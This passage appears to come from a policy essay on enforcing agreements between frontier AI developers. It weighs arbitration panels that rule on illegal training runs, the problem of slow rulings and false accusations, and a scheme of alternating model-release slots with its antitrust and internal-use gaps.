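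Slow rulings would be a serious problem. The Beagle Channel case took about six years, but at the rate of progress METR reports, even a six-month case would give a cheater time to train models that handle tasks three times as long. The panel could make the accused developer stop during the investigation, but then developers could use false accusations to halt their rivals. A one-month halt would give the accuser time to train models that handle tasks about 21% longer. The panel might discourage false accusations by imposing an equal halt on anyone whose accusation proves reckless.

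Engineers would keep what they learned from an illegal training run even after a halt, so some of the shift in power would remain. The panel would also need to see trade secrets, which is a reason to let inspectors report only whether a run had exceeded the limit. A court could enforce a ruling between two American companies, but in a dispute between the United States and China, the stronger side could reject it, as China rejected the South China Sea award. No ruling would bind a developer that had never signed the agreement.

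Under a system of alternating release slots, two developers would take turns releasing their most capable models, one every three months, with a coin toss deciding who goes first. The loser of the toss would have to wait only three months, and it could lose later slots if it cheated. Public releases are easy to see, so this rule would need far less inspection than a limit on training.

A release queue would also limit only public releases, which are the less important part of the race. A developer waiting for its slot could use an unreleased model to build the next one, and might end the wait stronger than the company whose turn it was. Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses this kind of internal use, but outsiders would find compliance much harder to check than a release date. A developer that expected its next model to be decisive would also care little about losing its place in the queue.

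Competitors that agree to take turns releasing models may break competition law, so the companies would probably need their government's permission. They would also lose customers to any developer outside the agreement that released a better model between slots. A three-month wait is a small stake in a contest between two companies, but it could make both lose their lead over a third.
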